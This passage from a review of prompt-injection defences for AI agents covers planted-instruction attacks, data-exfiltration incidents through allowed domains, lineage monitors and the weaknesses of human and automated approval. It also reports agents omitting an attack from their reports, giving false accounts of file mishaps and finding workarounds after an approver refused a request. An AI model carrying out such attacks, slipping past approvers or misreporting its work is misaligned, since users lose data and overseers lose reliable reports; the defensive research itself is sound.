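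Models differ far more in how often they comply when the planted command is better suited to the task. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about documents, again without tools, with a system prompt telling them to treat the documents as untrusted. When a planted command told the model to add the attacker's marker on a new line below its answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complied 94% of the time, GPT-5-nano 78% and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 2%. When the command was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, the rates were 31%, 30% and 1%.

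The added marker resembles the link at the end of Alice's summary. The answer above it can be correct, so a reader has little reason to be suspicious. The models could not take actions, so the gap between 94% and 2% comes entirely from differences in their own resistance.

There is less evidence on falsified status reports. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) provide the closest measurement in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, which looks at incomplete reports. They planted a memory file (project guidance that a coding agent loads at the start of each session) that advised leaving out defensive checks. In 18 sessions the agent's reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of the final messages to the developer mentioned it. Claude Code named the file more often, in about two thirds of its final messages. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything, so the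 experiment doesn't show how often an agent would falsely report that all tests passed if an attacker told it to.

### Insecure code

An agent that writes code can do harm through an edit the user requested. Estimates of how easily planted text causes this vary widely. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, put insecure instructions into code comments and had ten small open-weight models complete the code. Between 77% and 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks. But the ordinary tasks offered fewer chances to write insecure code, and the prompt told the models to complete whatever the comments marked as unfinished, so the models were following the user as much as the attacker.

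Santos de Moura and colleagues tested malicious memory files on more recent agents and found almost no effect. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. With 36 tasks and one run of each, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Insecure examples may be more effective than insecure instructions at getting agents to write insecure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in the other it lacked a safeguard such as a bounds check. Across five agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was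 insecure. When asked to explain the insecure choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project.

The effect was much smaller, at 3.4 points, when agents wrote whole web applications next to insecure ones. Neither experiment involved an attacker, but Sun and colleagues note that deliberately planted code would exploit the same mechanism. An attacker may therefore do better by planting a bad example in a project than by writing instructions, and a model's resistance to instructions would not stop this attack. A monitor would not stop it either, because the agent edits only the file that the user asked it to edit.

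### Remedies aimed at the content

A fixed output format limits how much the attacker can say. If Maya's report had to be a table of suppliers, delivery dates and amounts due, it would have no place for a link or bank details. However, the attacker could still get a false date into the date column. In Luo and Chen's tests, 99% of the successful fakes appeared inside the numbered list that the prompt had asked for. Restricting the answers to a list of known brands would have excluded the invented ones, but it would not have prevented a bias towards one real brand.

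Link filtering could have stopped the Slack attack. The monitor would extract each link from the message and treat it like a recipient, allowing only links from the request or a source the user named. That would also remove legitimate links in the article, since the article is untrusted. The attacker could also replace the link with a phone number or the name of a product to search for, which may work just as well.

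Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could certify content as well as identity. This seems most promising for facts that have an obvious owner. For example, Northgate could sign its bank details, and the assistant could refuse to repeat any bank details without a valid signature. But a signature only shows who vouches for a statement, not whether it is true, so signed content could still include a hotel's own advertising.

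For the open web, Luo and Chen tried a rougher substitute, reordering the search results so that edited publications came first and sites where anyone can post came last. This lowered the share of fake recommendations from 50.4% to 42.1% on six open-weight models. A stricter filter, which required a brand to appear in at least four of the ten pages, caught 90% of the fakes but removed 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations. *Voluntary Servitude* proposes weighing a safety claim by how independent its sources are. That should help against copies of one claim, but an attacker can make several reviews look independent by writing them under different names.

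A second model could read the text before it goes out. Munir and colleagues tried this with Phi-3, a small and now old model, which missed about a third of the insecure code. Combining it with two conventional code scanners still missed about a quarter. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents using much stronger models identified the flaw 69.9% of the time when asked to review insecure code they had just written. That is not clearly better, though the tests are too different to compare closely. Sun and colleagues' reviews covered only flawed code, so they don't show how often the agents would flag safe code.

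If the second model reads the supplier emails, the attacker's instructions can influence it too, but if it reads only the finished report, it has nothing to compare Northgate's account number with. Either way, the defence again depends on a model's judgement, though the attacker may now have to fool two models instead of one.

Warning the model can backfire. When Luo and Chen told their models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, the rate of fake recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They think the warning drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have passed over.

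Liu and colleagues changed the input instead, showing the models pictures of the documents. This reduced compliance in most cases, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still added the attacker's marker 47% of the time. When the attacker could try up to eight versions of the command, most of the benefit disappeared for two of the three models tested.

### Whether the harm is minor

One could reply that this harm matters much less than a stolen file or payment. Narisetty and colleagues write that when an agent with tools follows an attacker's instructions, the damage is "not a bad sentence but an action". *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a paper on attacks against email agents, tests defence prompts that classify summarising and explaining messages as low-risk, and sending or deleting them as high-impact.

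Some benchmarks don't test for harmful content. The five malicious goals in the tests by Zhao and colleagues are stealing protected information, changing security settings, running unsafe code, sending out a summary of the inbox and transferring cryptocurrency. An agent could block all of these attacks and still mislead its user in every reply. AgentDojo does include content, but it gives a hotel recommendation the same weight as a fraudulent payment when it counts successful attacks. The 23 hotel cases in ROPE's results might have led to nothing worse than a disappointing stay for a real user.

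The harm the text does depends mostly on who acts on it. In the earlier formula *f* × *g*, harmful text in a permitted message has *g* = 1 because the monitor lets all of it through. The share of attempts that end in a loss is then *f* × *r*, where *f* is still the rate at which the model complies and *r* is the share of these messages that the reader acts on.

If Daniel files the report unread, *r* is zero and the false account number has no effect. If he uses that number to pay Northgate's next invoice, the company loses as much as it would have if the assistant had sent the money. A check on the assistant's payment tool would not prevent this, because Daniel makes the payment. He may call Northgate first, and that extra chance to catch the error is a reason to rate false text as less serious than direct theft.

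The chance falls when nobody reads the text closely. Sun and colleagues warn that agents now produce so much code that reviewing it is becoming largely infeasible. When the reader is another agent, *r* depends on that agent's own resistance. The notification agent, for example, mistook an instruction planted in a colleague's message for a request from its user. Narisetty and colleagues emphasize actions, but they expect this undefended channel to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

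## Misuse of tools and steps the workflow allows

A false report to Daniel does no damage until he acts on it. A hijacked agent can also do damage directly, through tool calls the policy permits. It may put a wrong value into a permitted call, take the wrong branch of a fixed plan, or combine several permitted steps into a result the user has forbidden.

### Wrong values that pass the check

A policy usually has to accept a range of values, because its author can't know the right one in advance. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives a sample policy for an agent that approves invoices. The vendor must be in an approved registry, the amount may not exceed $50,000, and a person must confirm any amount above $10,000. If an attacker gets the agent to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the monitor that enforces the policy rejects the call.

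Suppose instead that Acme is in the registry and has billed the company $4,000, and a planted note gets the agent to approve $9,000. The approval passes every check, and no person sees it. The policy still limits the loss to $10,000 per invoice, and only someone who can collect money as an approved vendor gains from it. But the attacker can repeat the trick, and ten false approvals of $9,000 come to $90,000. A monthly cap per vendor would limit the total, though it would also delay payments to honest vendors in a busy month.

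The article also recommends checking the amount against the company's own records instead of the figure in an email. That would catch the $9,000 if someone had recorded the $4,000 debt independently, so the company would have to record every purchase before the agent could pay for it. Some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing, have no such record to check against. For these, the article recommends falling back on human review and keeping mistakes reversible.

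Model resistance can help when the model has evidence that something is wrong. An agent that has read both a $4,000 invoice and a note asking for $9,000 has good reason to stop. In the seven cases where an attacker's value got past ROPE, the agent may have had less evidence of a problem.

A value can also become dangerous after the developer has approved it. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. The attacker put instructions into the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent sensitive customer records to an outside domain. According to O'Reilly, Salesforce still listed that domain as trusted after its registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Removing expired domains from the list takes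 little effort, so the attack reflects poor maintenance more than a limit of enforcement.

### Branches an attacker can choose

A plan fixed in advance stops an attacker from adding steps, but most useful plans contain choices. Suppose Maya's assistant plans to pay a supplier's invoice today if the supplier warns that a delivery is at risk, and otherwise to leave it for Friday's review. Anybody who can get such a warning into the mailbox can trigger the early payment. The planning model wrote both branches without reading any email, so the warning didn't alter the plan, and the workflow allows the payment because it is one of the planned steps.

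Foerster and colleagues, who named this attack branch steering, counted the branches, or decision points, in the plans of agents that operate a computer through its screen. About 24 of the 40 branches in a typical plan depended on what a model reported seeing. Plans for AgentDojo's simpler tasks had about four branches, two of which depended on a model's output. Adding branches makes the agent more useful but gives the attacker more decisions to influence.

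The researchers' main attack uses a fake cookie notice. The planner can't predict which page will show a real one, so the plan has a quarantined model check the screen for a notice and return its position. The model may return the position of the fake instead. The attack succeeded every time when the plan handled cookie notices in much the same way as the researchers' sample code. It failed against some plans that searched specifically for a button, because an ordinary image advertisement can't contain a real button.

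Foerster and colleagues then tried two redundancy checks, which halt the task if a second opinion suggests that the screen-reading model has been fooled. In the first, another model compares its answer with the page's underlying code. The second adds a further model that examines the screenshot. The results were poor:

| Check | Attacks flagged | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm | Browser tasks with a false alarm |
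|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Page code and screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the second check faced a harder version of the attack, in which the advertisement can also change how the page's code appears. The false alarms are counts over up to five attempts at each task. All these rates are rough because there were so few runs, but a check that misses about half of the attacks and interrupts a good share of ordinary browsing is hard to recommend. The second check also raised the cost of running the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37.

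Another attack evaded both checks. The researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the screen-reading model chose a link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason for it. On a site about medicines, the user wanted the natural products database, but the agent clicked on a particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. The researchers demonstrated this on one page, against a small open model whose internals the attacker could use to design the image. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, whose internals are secret.

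The harm branch steering can do depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues rank the attacker's possible goals by how many times the attacker must fool the screen-reading model. Sending the agent to a malicious site or making the task fail takes one success. Diverting a payment is much harder because the user's task must already involve a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must mislead at least two lookups consistently, such as the one for the recipient field and the one for the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and then sends something, and the attacker must corrupt both steps. The researchers consider such plans uncommon outside narrow uses. That may be true of the computer tasks they studied, but an office assistant like Maya's reads messages and sends reports every week.

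Training a model to ignore planted instructions would do little against the fake cookie notice, which doesn't instruct the model to do anything. The model has to recognise that the notice is fake. Foerster and colleagues remark that people can clearly see the fake notices are part of an advertisement, so a model with better vision could probably do better than the ones they tested.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

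In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) distinguish local from cumulative violations. A *local violation* is visible in the proposed call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. A *cumulative violation* is visible only to someone who also knows the earlier steps.

In their main example, an agent checks a company's supplier invoices, and the user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". One vendor has planted instructions in a note. After reading it, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and proposes sending it to the auditor. The email tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a monitor that examines only this call will allow it. An attacker would gain little from this unless he could read the auditor's files, but the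 auditor still receives the raw rows against the user's explicit instructions.

To catch the violation, the monitor needs to know where the contents of report.csv came from. Hossain and colleagues use *lineage tracking*. A recorder outside the model logs each tool call that the agent actually makes, with its inputs and effects, and disregards the agent's own account of what it did. When a call writes a file, the new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

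L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

Here *z*′ is the new file, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the inputs the recorder observed, and L is the set of recorded ancestors. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file counts as descended from the raw rows even if it contains none of their content.

The monitor can't judge a file only by the data it came from, because legitimate totals come from the same rows. It therefore also checks how the agent produced the file against the restriction the user stated. "Summary totals only" allows a file of sums but not a copy of the rows. The reader lists in FIDES are too coarse to make this distinction. Under its permitted-flow policy, the totals inherit the label of the rows, so a rule that keeps the rows from the auditor also keeps the totals from him.

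The monitor returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues designed it partly to give human approvers better evidence, but they also tested it with no person involved. On 120 scripted violations it raised 107 correct alerts (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. On 120 matching harmless cases it raised five false alerts.

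They then ran two agents under attack, with and without a gate that blocked any call the monitor judged a violation or unknown. For an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, the gate cut the share of attacks that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. For one using Qwen3-8B the share fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. Further tests on the Llama agent removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder:

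| Version tested | Cumulative violations detected | Attacks with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| No lineage links between files | 48 of 80 | 18 of 120 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 of 80 | 27 of 120 |
| Full monitor, adaptive attacks | 60 of 80 | 12 of 120 |
| Full monitor, incomplete log | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 |

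Without memory of earlier steps, the monitor missed most cumulative violations. Adaptive attacks doubled the number of successes. The researchers had fixed these attacks beforehand, so an attacker who kept revising them might do better still. With an incomplete log, the gate prevented most of the harm by blocking whatever the monitor couldn't judge, but the agent then completed only 76.7% of ordinary runs, against 83.3% with a full log. Real companies' logs often have gaps, so the lower figure may be more realistic. The tests also reused 24 attack templates many times, so the results are less certain than if every run had used a different attack.

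The Llama agent proposed the unsafe action in 58 of the 120 attacks, so in the earlier notation *f* was about 48%. The gate lowered *g* from about 90% to about 10%. Both models are small and old, and a current frontier model would probably comply much less often. It would also have a better chance of resisting this attack than the one with Northgate's bank details, because the user's restriction is in its input and plainly conflicts with an instruction to copy the raw rows into the auditor's file.

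### Product incidents

Security researchers have shown similar combinations in commercial products, where the agent used access its user had given it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the simplest case, an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. The agent connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools.

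The attacker posts an issue, such as a bug report, containing planted instructions in the user's public repository, where anyone may post one. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the user's private repositories and publishes what it finds by proposing a change to the public one. In the demonstration, an agent running on Claude 4 Opus revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

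The user's account allowed the agent to read the issues, read the private repositories and propose a change. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack exploited no bug in the server, and the agent could reach private data because the server works through the user's account. By default, Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each call. Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, but gives no figures.

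Invariant Labs, which offers software for enforcing such rules, proposes restricting the agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public repository, the monitor refuses any call to a private one. This would have stopped the attack, but it also rules out every task that spans repositories, such as updating a program after a change to a library it depends on. The company points out that the agent keeps its full abilities within the one repository. A less restrictive rule would let the agent read any repository but stop private data from reaching a public one. That requires lineage tracking, and it would hinder a developer who wants to publish code that began as a private project.

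GitHub (2025) later introduced a narrower remedy, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other credentials. The scan interferes with very little legitimate work. But the demonstration leaked a salary, which isn't a credential, so the scan would probably not have stopped it.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the user, relied on both permitted steps and gaps in enforcement. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats. If the search returns the attacker's email, text planted in it can get Copilot to put private information in the web address of an image. The user's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, which sends the address out.

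Copilot was allowed to search the mailbox and files and to put an image in its answer. The browser was allowed to load images from a list of domains, most of them Microsoft's. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, reports that the final step used a Microsoft Teams domain on that list, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server. Other safeguards failed outright. A classifier for planted instructions missed the email because it seemed to address the human recipient, and a filter meant to remove outside links did not cover one way of writing them.

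A monitor that checked only Copilot's tool calls would not have caught the leak, because the browser sent the data while displaying the answer. Blocking automatic image loading would have prevented the version that needed no click, but users would have lost pictures in their answers. A link in the answer could still have leaked data if the user clicked on it. Ravia argues more broadly that an email from outside the organisation shouldn't be able to draw on internal data. Applied strictly, this principle would prevent Copilot from using outside email and internal files in the same answer. Maya could then no longer use it for valuable tasks such as checking whether a supplier's quote matches the company's price list.

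Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more methods of attacking Copilot that need no click, known together as ReLeak.

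The third case concerns Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork was released, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that planted instructions could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's account. By default, Cowork can send web traffic only to a list of approved domains. Willison (2026) explains that the list included the domain of Anthropic's API, which customers can use to store files. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's API key, so Cowork uploaded the files to the attacker's account, where he could collect them later.

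Cowork was allowed to read the files and contact Anthropic's domain. A stricter policy would permit uploads only to the user's own account, but enforcing it would require inspecting each encrypted request to see whose key it carried. The policy would also block people who legitimately use a second account, such as a developer testing a product with an employer's key. Blocking the domain entirely would be simpler, but programs that rely on Anthropic's models would then stop working inside Cowork. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

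In ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and the Cowork attack, the data left through a domain that the policy allowed. A list of allowed domains is easy to write and check, but it doesn't show who will be able to read the data once it arrives.

A more resistant model could have refused to follow the planted text in all these incidents, but model resistance can't prevent every misuse of an agent's access. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant's software didn't check whether the click was real, so the model received what looked like an ordinary request from its user, with no planted instruction to resist. Only software outside the model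 could have detected the forged click, and the check would have required no extra effort from the user.

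## Approvers who are shown a misleading request

No policy can verify that Northgate has really changed banks, but Maya can phone the supplier and ask. Agents that can take serious actions therefore usually have an approval step, in which the agent pauses and an *approver*, either a person or a separate model, allows or refuses the action. This also lets a company keep a tool it wouldn't trust an agent to use alone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval.

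Approval is a weak safeguard when a hijacked agent writes the description that the approver reads, because the approver judges only the agent's account of the action. Designers have tried giving approvers more evidence and having trusted software, instead of the agent, describe the action.

### How much evidence an approver needs

Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor traced the auditor's file back to the raw invoice rows, also tested what an approver should see. In their study, from November 2026, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

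| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

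The last screen put the user's rule at the top and added a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the pending one. In the auditor case, volunteers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They still had to decide whether this broke the rule.

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the evidence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Only 20 people used each screen. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the organised version, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

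The extra evidence also has drawbacks, which matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the study's rates, replacing the first screen with the last would stop about three more unsafe requests, refuse about 58 more legitimate ones, and add nearly five hours of reading. That may still be worthwhile if a refusal wastes a few minutes and an unsafe approval means losing a customer database. But the volunteers knew that judging requests was their whole job, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. People who rarely see an attack would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

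### Tying an approval to one exact action

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules from 2018 contain a similar requirement. The code that authorises a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code.

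Their design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), applies this to all of an agent's serious actions. Let *q* be the tool call that the agent proposes. A gateway on a separate machine converts it into a standard description

Δ = Canon(*q*)

which records the tool, its inputs and all the recipients, accounts or files it would reach. The gateway's own code draws the approval card from Δ. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, their phone signs a message that depends on

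*h* = H(Δ)

where H is a hash function, which turns Δ into a short code that changes if any part of Δ changes. The gateway then runs the stored Δ once and ignores any other version the agent submits. If Maya approves a payment of £4,000 to one account, the agent can't use her approval to pay £9,000 or to pay a different account.

Many existing systems don't connect approval and execution so tightly. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In eight of them, they could measure whether an action could change between approval and execution, and in four of those it could.

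A proof made with an automated prover also shows that ASU runs an action as approved only if the user approved that same action. The proof assumes that users base their decisions on the trusted part of the card, not the agent's explanation, so it can't show that users read the card properly.

To test the display, the researchers used 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them, first from the agent's description and then from the trusted card. The share of harmful requests they refused rose from 30% with the description to 98% with the card. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90% with the card.

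The first figure is low mostly because the approver lacked information. Some harmful and harmless requests had identical descriptions, so even a perfect approver couldn't have told them apart. A more capable approver would therefore still need a trusted display.

However, the models refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, as 88 of the 103 cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real reports. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. Eleven harmless requests are too few to settle how often the card leads models to refuse harmless requests, but the rate may be low if the card shows normal content.

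The paper has no human data. Its other approvers are simulated, and the card did not help one that trusted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible.

A trusted card also can't show whether the action is a good idea. If an attacker has replaced Northgate's account number in an email, the card will accurately display a payment to the attacker's account. ASU can flag a recipient the user has never paid, which would give Maya a reason to phone. If she approves anyway, the signature proves only that she approved the wrong account.

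### Approval fatigue

A good approval card helps little if the approver has stopped reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and a careful approver would allow them too, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, but nothing disguised the danger. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen, probably because they had no other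 work to do.

People's own accounts are only slightly more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

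Many users turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the figure at about 20% of sessions for new users and reports that more experienced users grant the agent more autonomy.

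These habits have contributed to accidents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. People are more likely to post about a disaster than an uneventful session, so these counts don't show how often approval fails.

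People can approve actions that go beyond the task even when they have had little time to tire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions, although the descriptions were accurate and the session took only minutes. Some approvals were reasonable. Most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the figure to about 32%.

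Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about the extra actions, they approved 66.8%. No attacker was involved, but the result is evidence against the idea that people will use approval to hold an agent to its original task, since many will accept an unrequested action if it looks useful.

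Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the approver's attention. He models the chance that an approver catches a dangerous action as

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where ℓ is the number of requests already reviewed and *C* is the number a person can review before getting tired. With *C* = 25, the approver is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each one until only 20% of dangerous actions are caught.

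Turan applied this to 125 actions that an agent might take, most of them difficult to judge. When the approver had to review them all, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When software sent only the riskiest-looking 64% for review, 42% got through. Some dangerous actions then ran without review, but the approver was less tired when reviewing the others. With *C* = 50, the best policy sent 72% for review.

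This result follows from the assumed curve, and Turan says it is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's experiment supports the decline but contradicts the assumption that a fresh approver catches everything. The best number of requests for a real office is unknown. It is also unclear which requests to drop, since three model-simulated reviewers in Turan's study agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

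Systems can ask users for approval less often if agents' actions are reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together. It interrupts the agent only for sensitive accesses, such as reading a secret key, which can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less user input and matched the usual success rate. This works well for file edits but not for emails, because the recipient may read the message before the review begins.

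### Automated approvers

Companies now also use models as approvers, partly because models don't get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one as a preview in March. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans web pages, files and other tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The second is a classifier, itself a language model, that checks most actions that could do serious harm before they run. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must turn to a person.

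The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. A hijacked agent therefore can't argue for its action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell where a value came from. If Maya asks the agent to pay Northgate using the details in Northgate's email, the classifier receives her request and the proposed account number but not the email, so it can't check that the number matches the one in the email.

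In the experiment with the paid testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and Auto Mode does worse on subtler ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Auto Mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

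The classifier also skips file edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them later. If an attacker gets the agent to write insecure code there, Auto Mode isn't designed to stop it.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running with Auto Mode. However, the average success rate without an approver was only 0.09%. As in the CaMeL tests on GPT-5.5, the models' own resistance left almost no attacks to stop.

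The same test shows the effect of OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer, and 5.83% with Auto-review on, so the approver stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models still did much better without an approver than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the gap between current products may differ.

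According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent still works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews its requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven, and the agent found another way forward in four of those seven cases. Only three requests reached a person.

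In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deleting and altering data, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses minor. They also found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and they don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. In that respect, an automated approver is closer to model resistance than to ROPE's verifier.

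### What approval leaves to the model

A trusted display can show the approver the exact tool call because the call already exists when approval is requested. Plans, questions and progress reports have no underlying call to show, so the approver depends on what the model writes. A hijacked agent that misdescribes its plan is the most serious case, because users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests.

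Truthful reports also matter after the action, especially if a company reviews work afterward instead of approving it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted in some of the incidents they studied. In 68% of those, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. Prompt injection was a factor in only 21 of their 290 reports, so agents can misreport their work without any attacker. Salerno and colleagues found that 62.6% of the practitioners they surveyed had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. A log kept outside the model can show which files changed, but it often can't show why, or whether the agent ran adequate tests.

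The model also affects how many requests the approver has to read. Software can cap the number, as ASU does, but a cap may delay necessary requests along with needless ones. A better-behaved model can often avoid making a request by doing the task within its existing permissions. OpenAI's agent often found another way forward after Auto-review refused a request, and it could have avoided those requests by trying the other way first. Reducing requests could help considerably when the approver is a person, because people catch fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulate.

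## How well models resist injected instructions on their own

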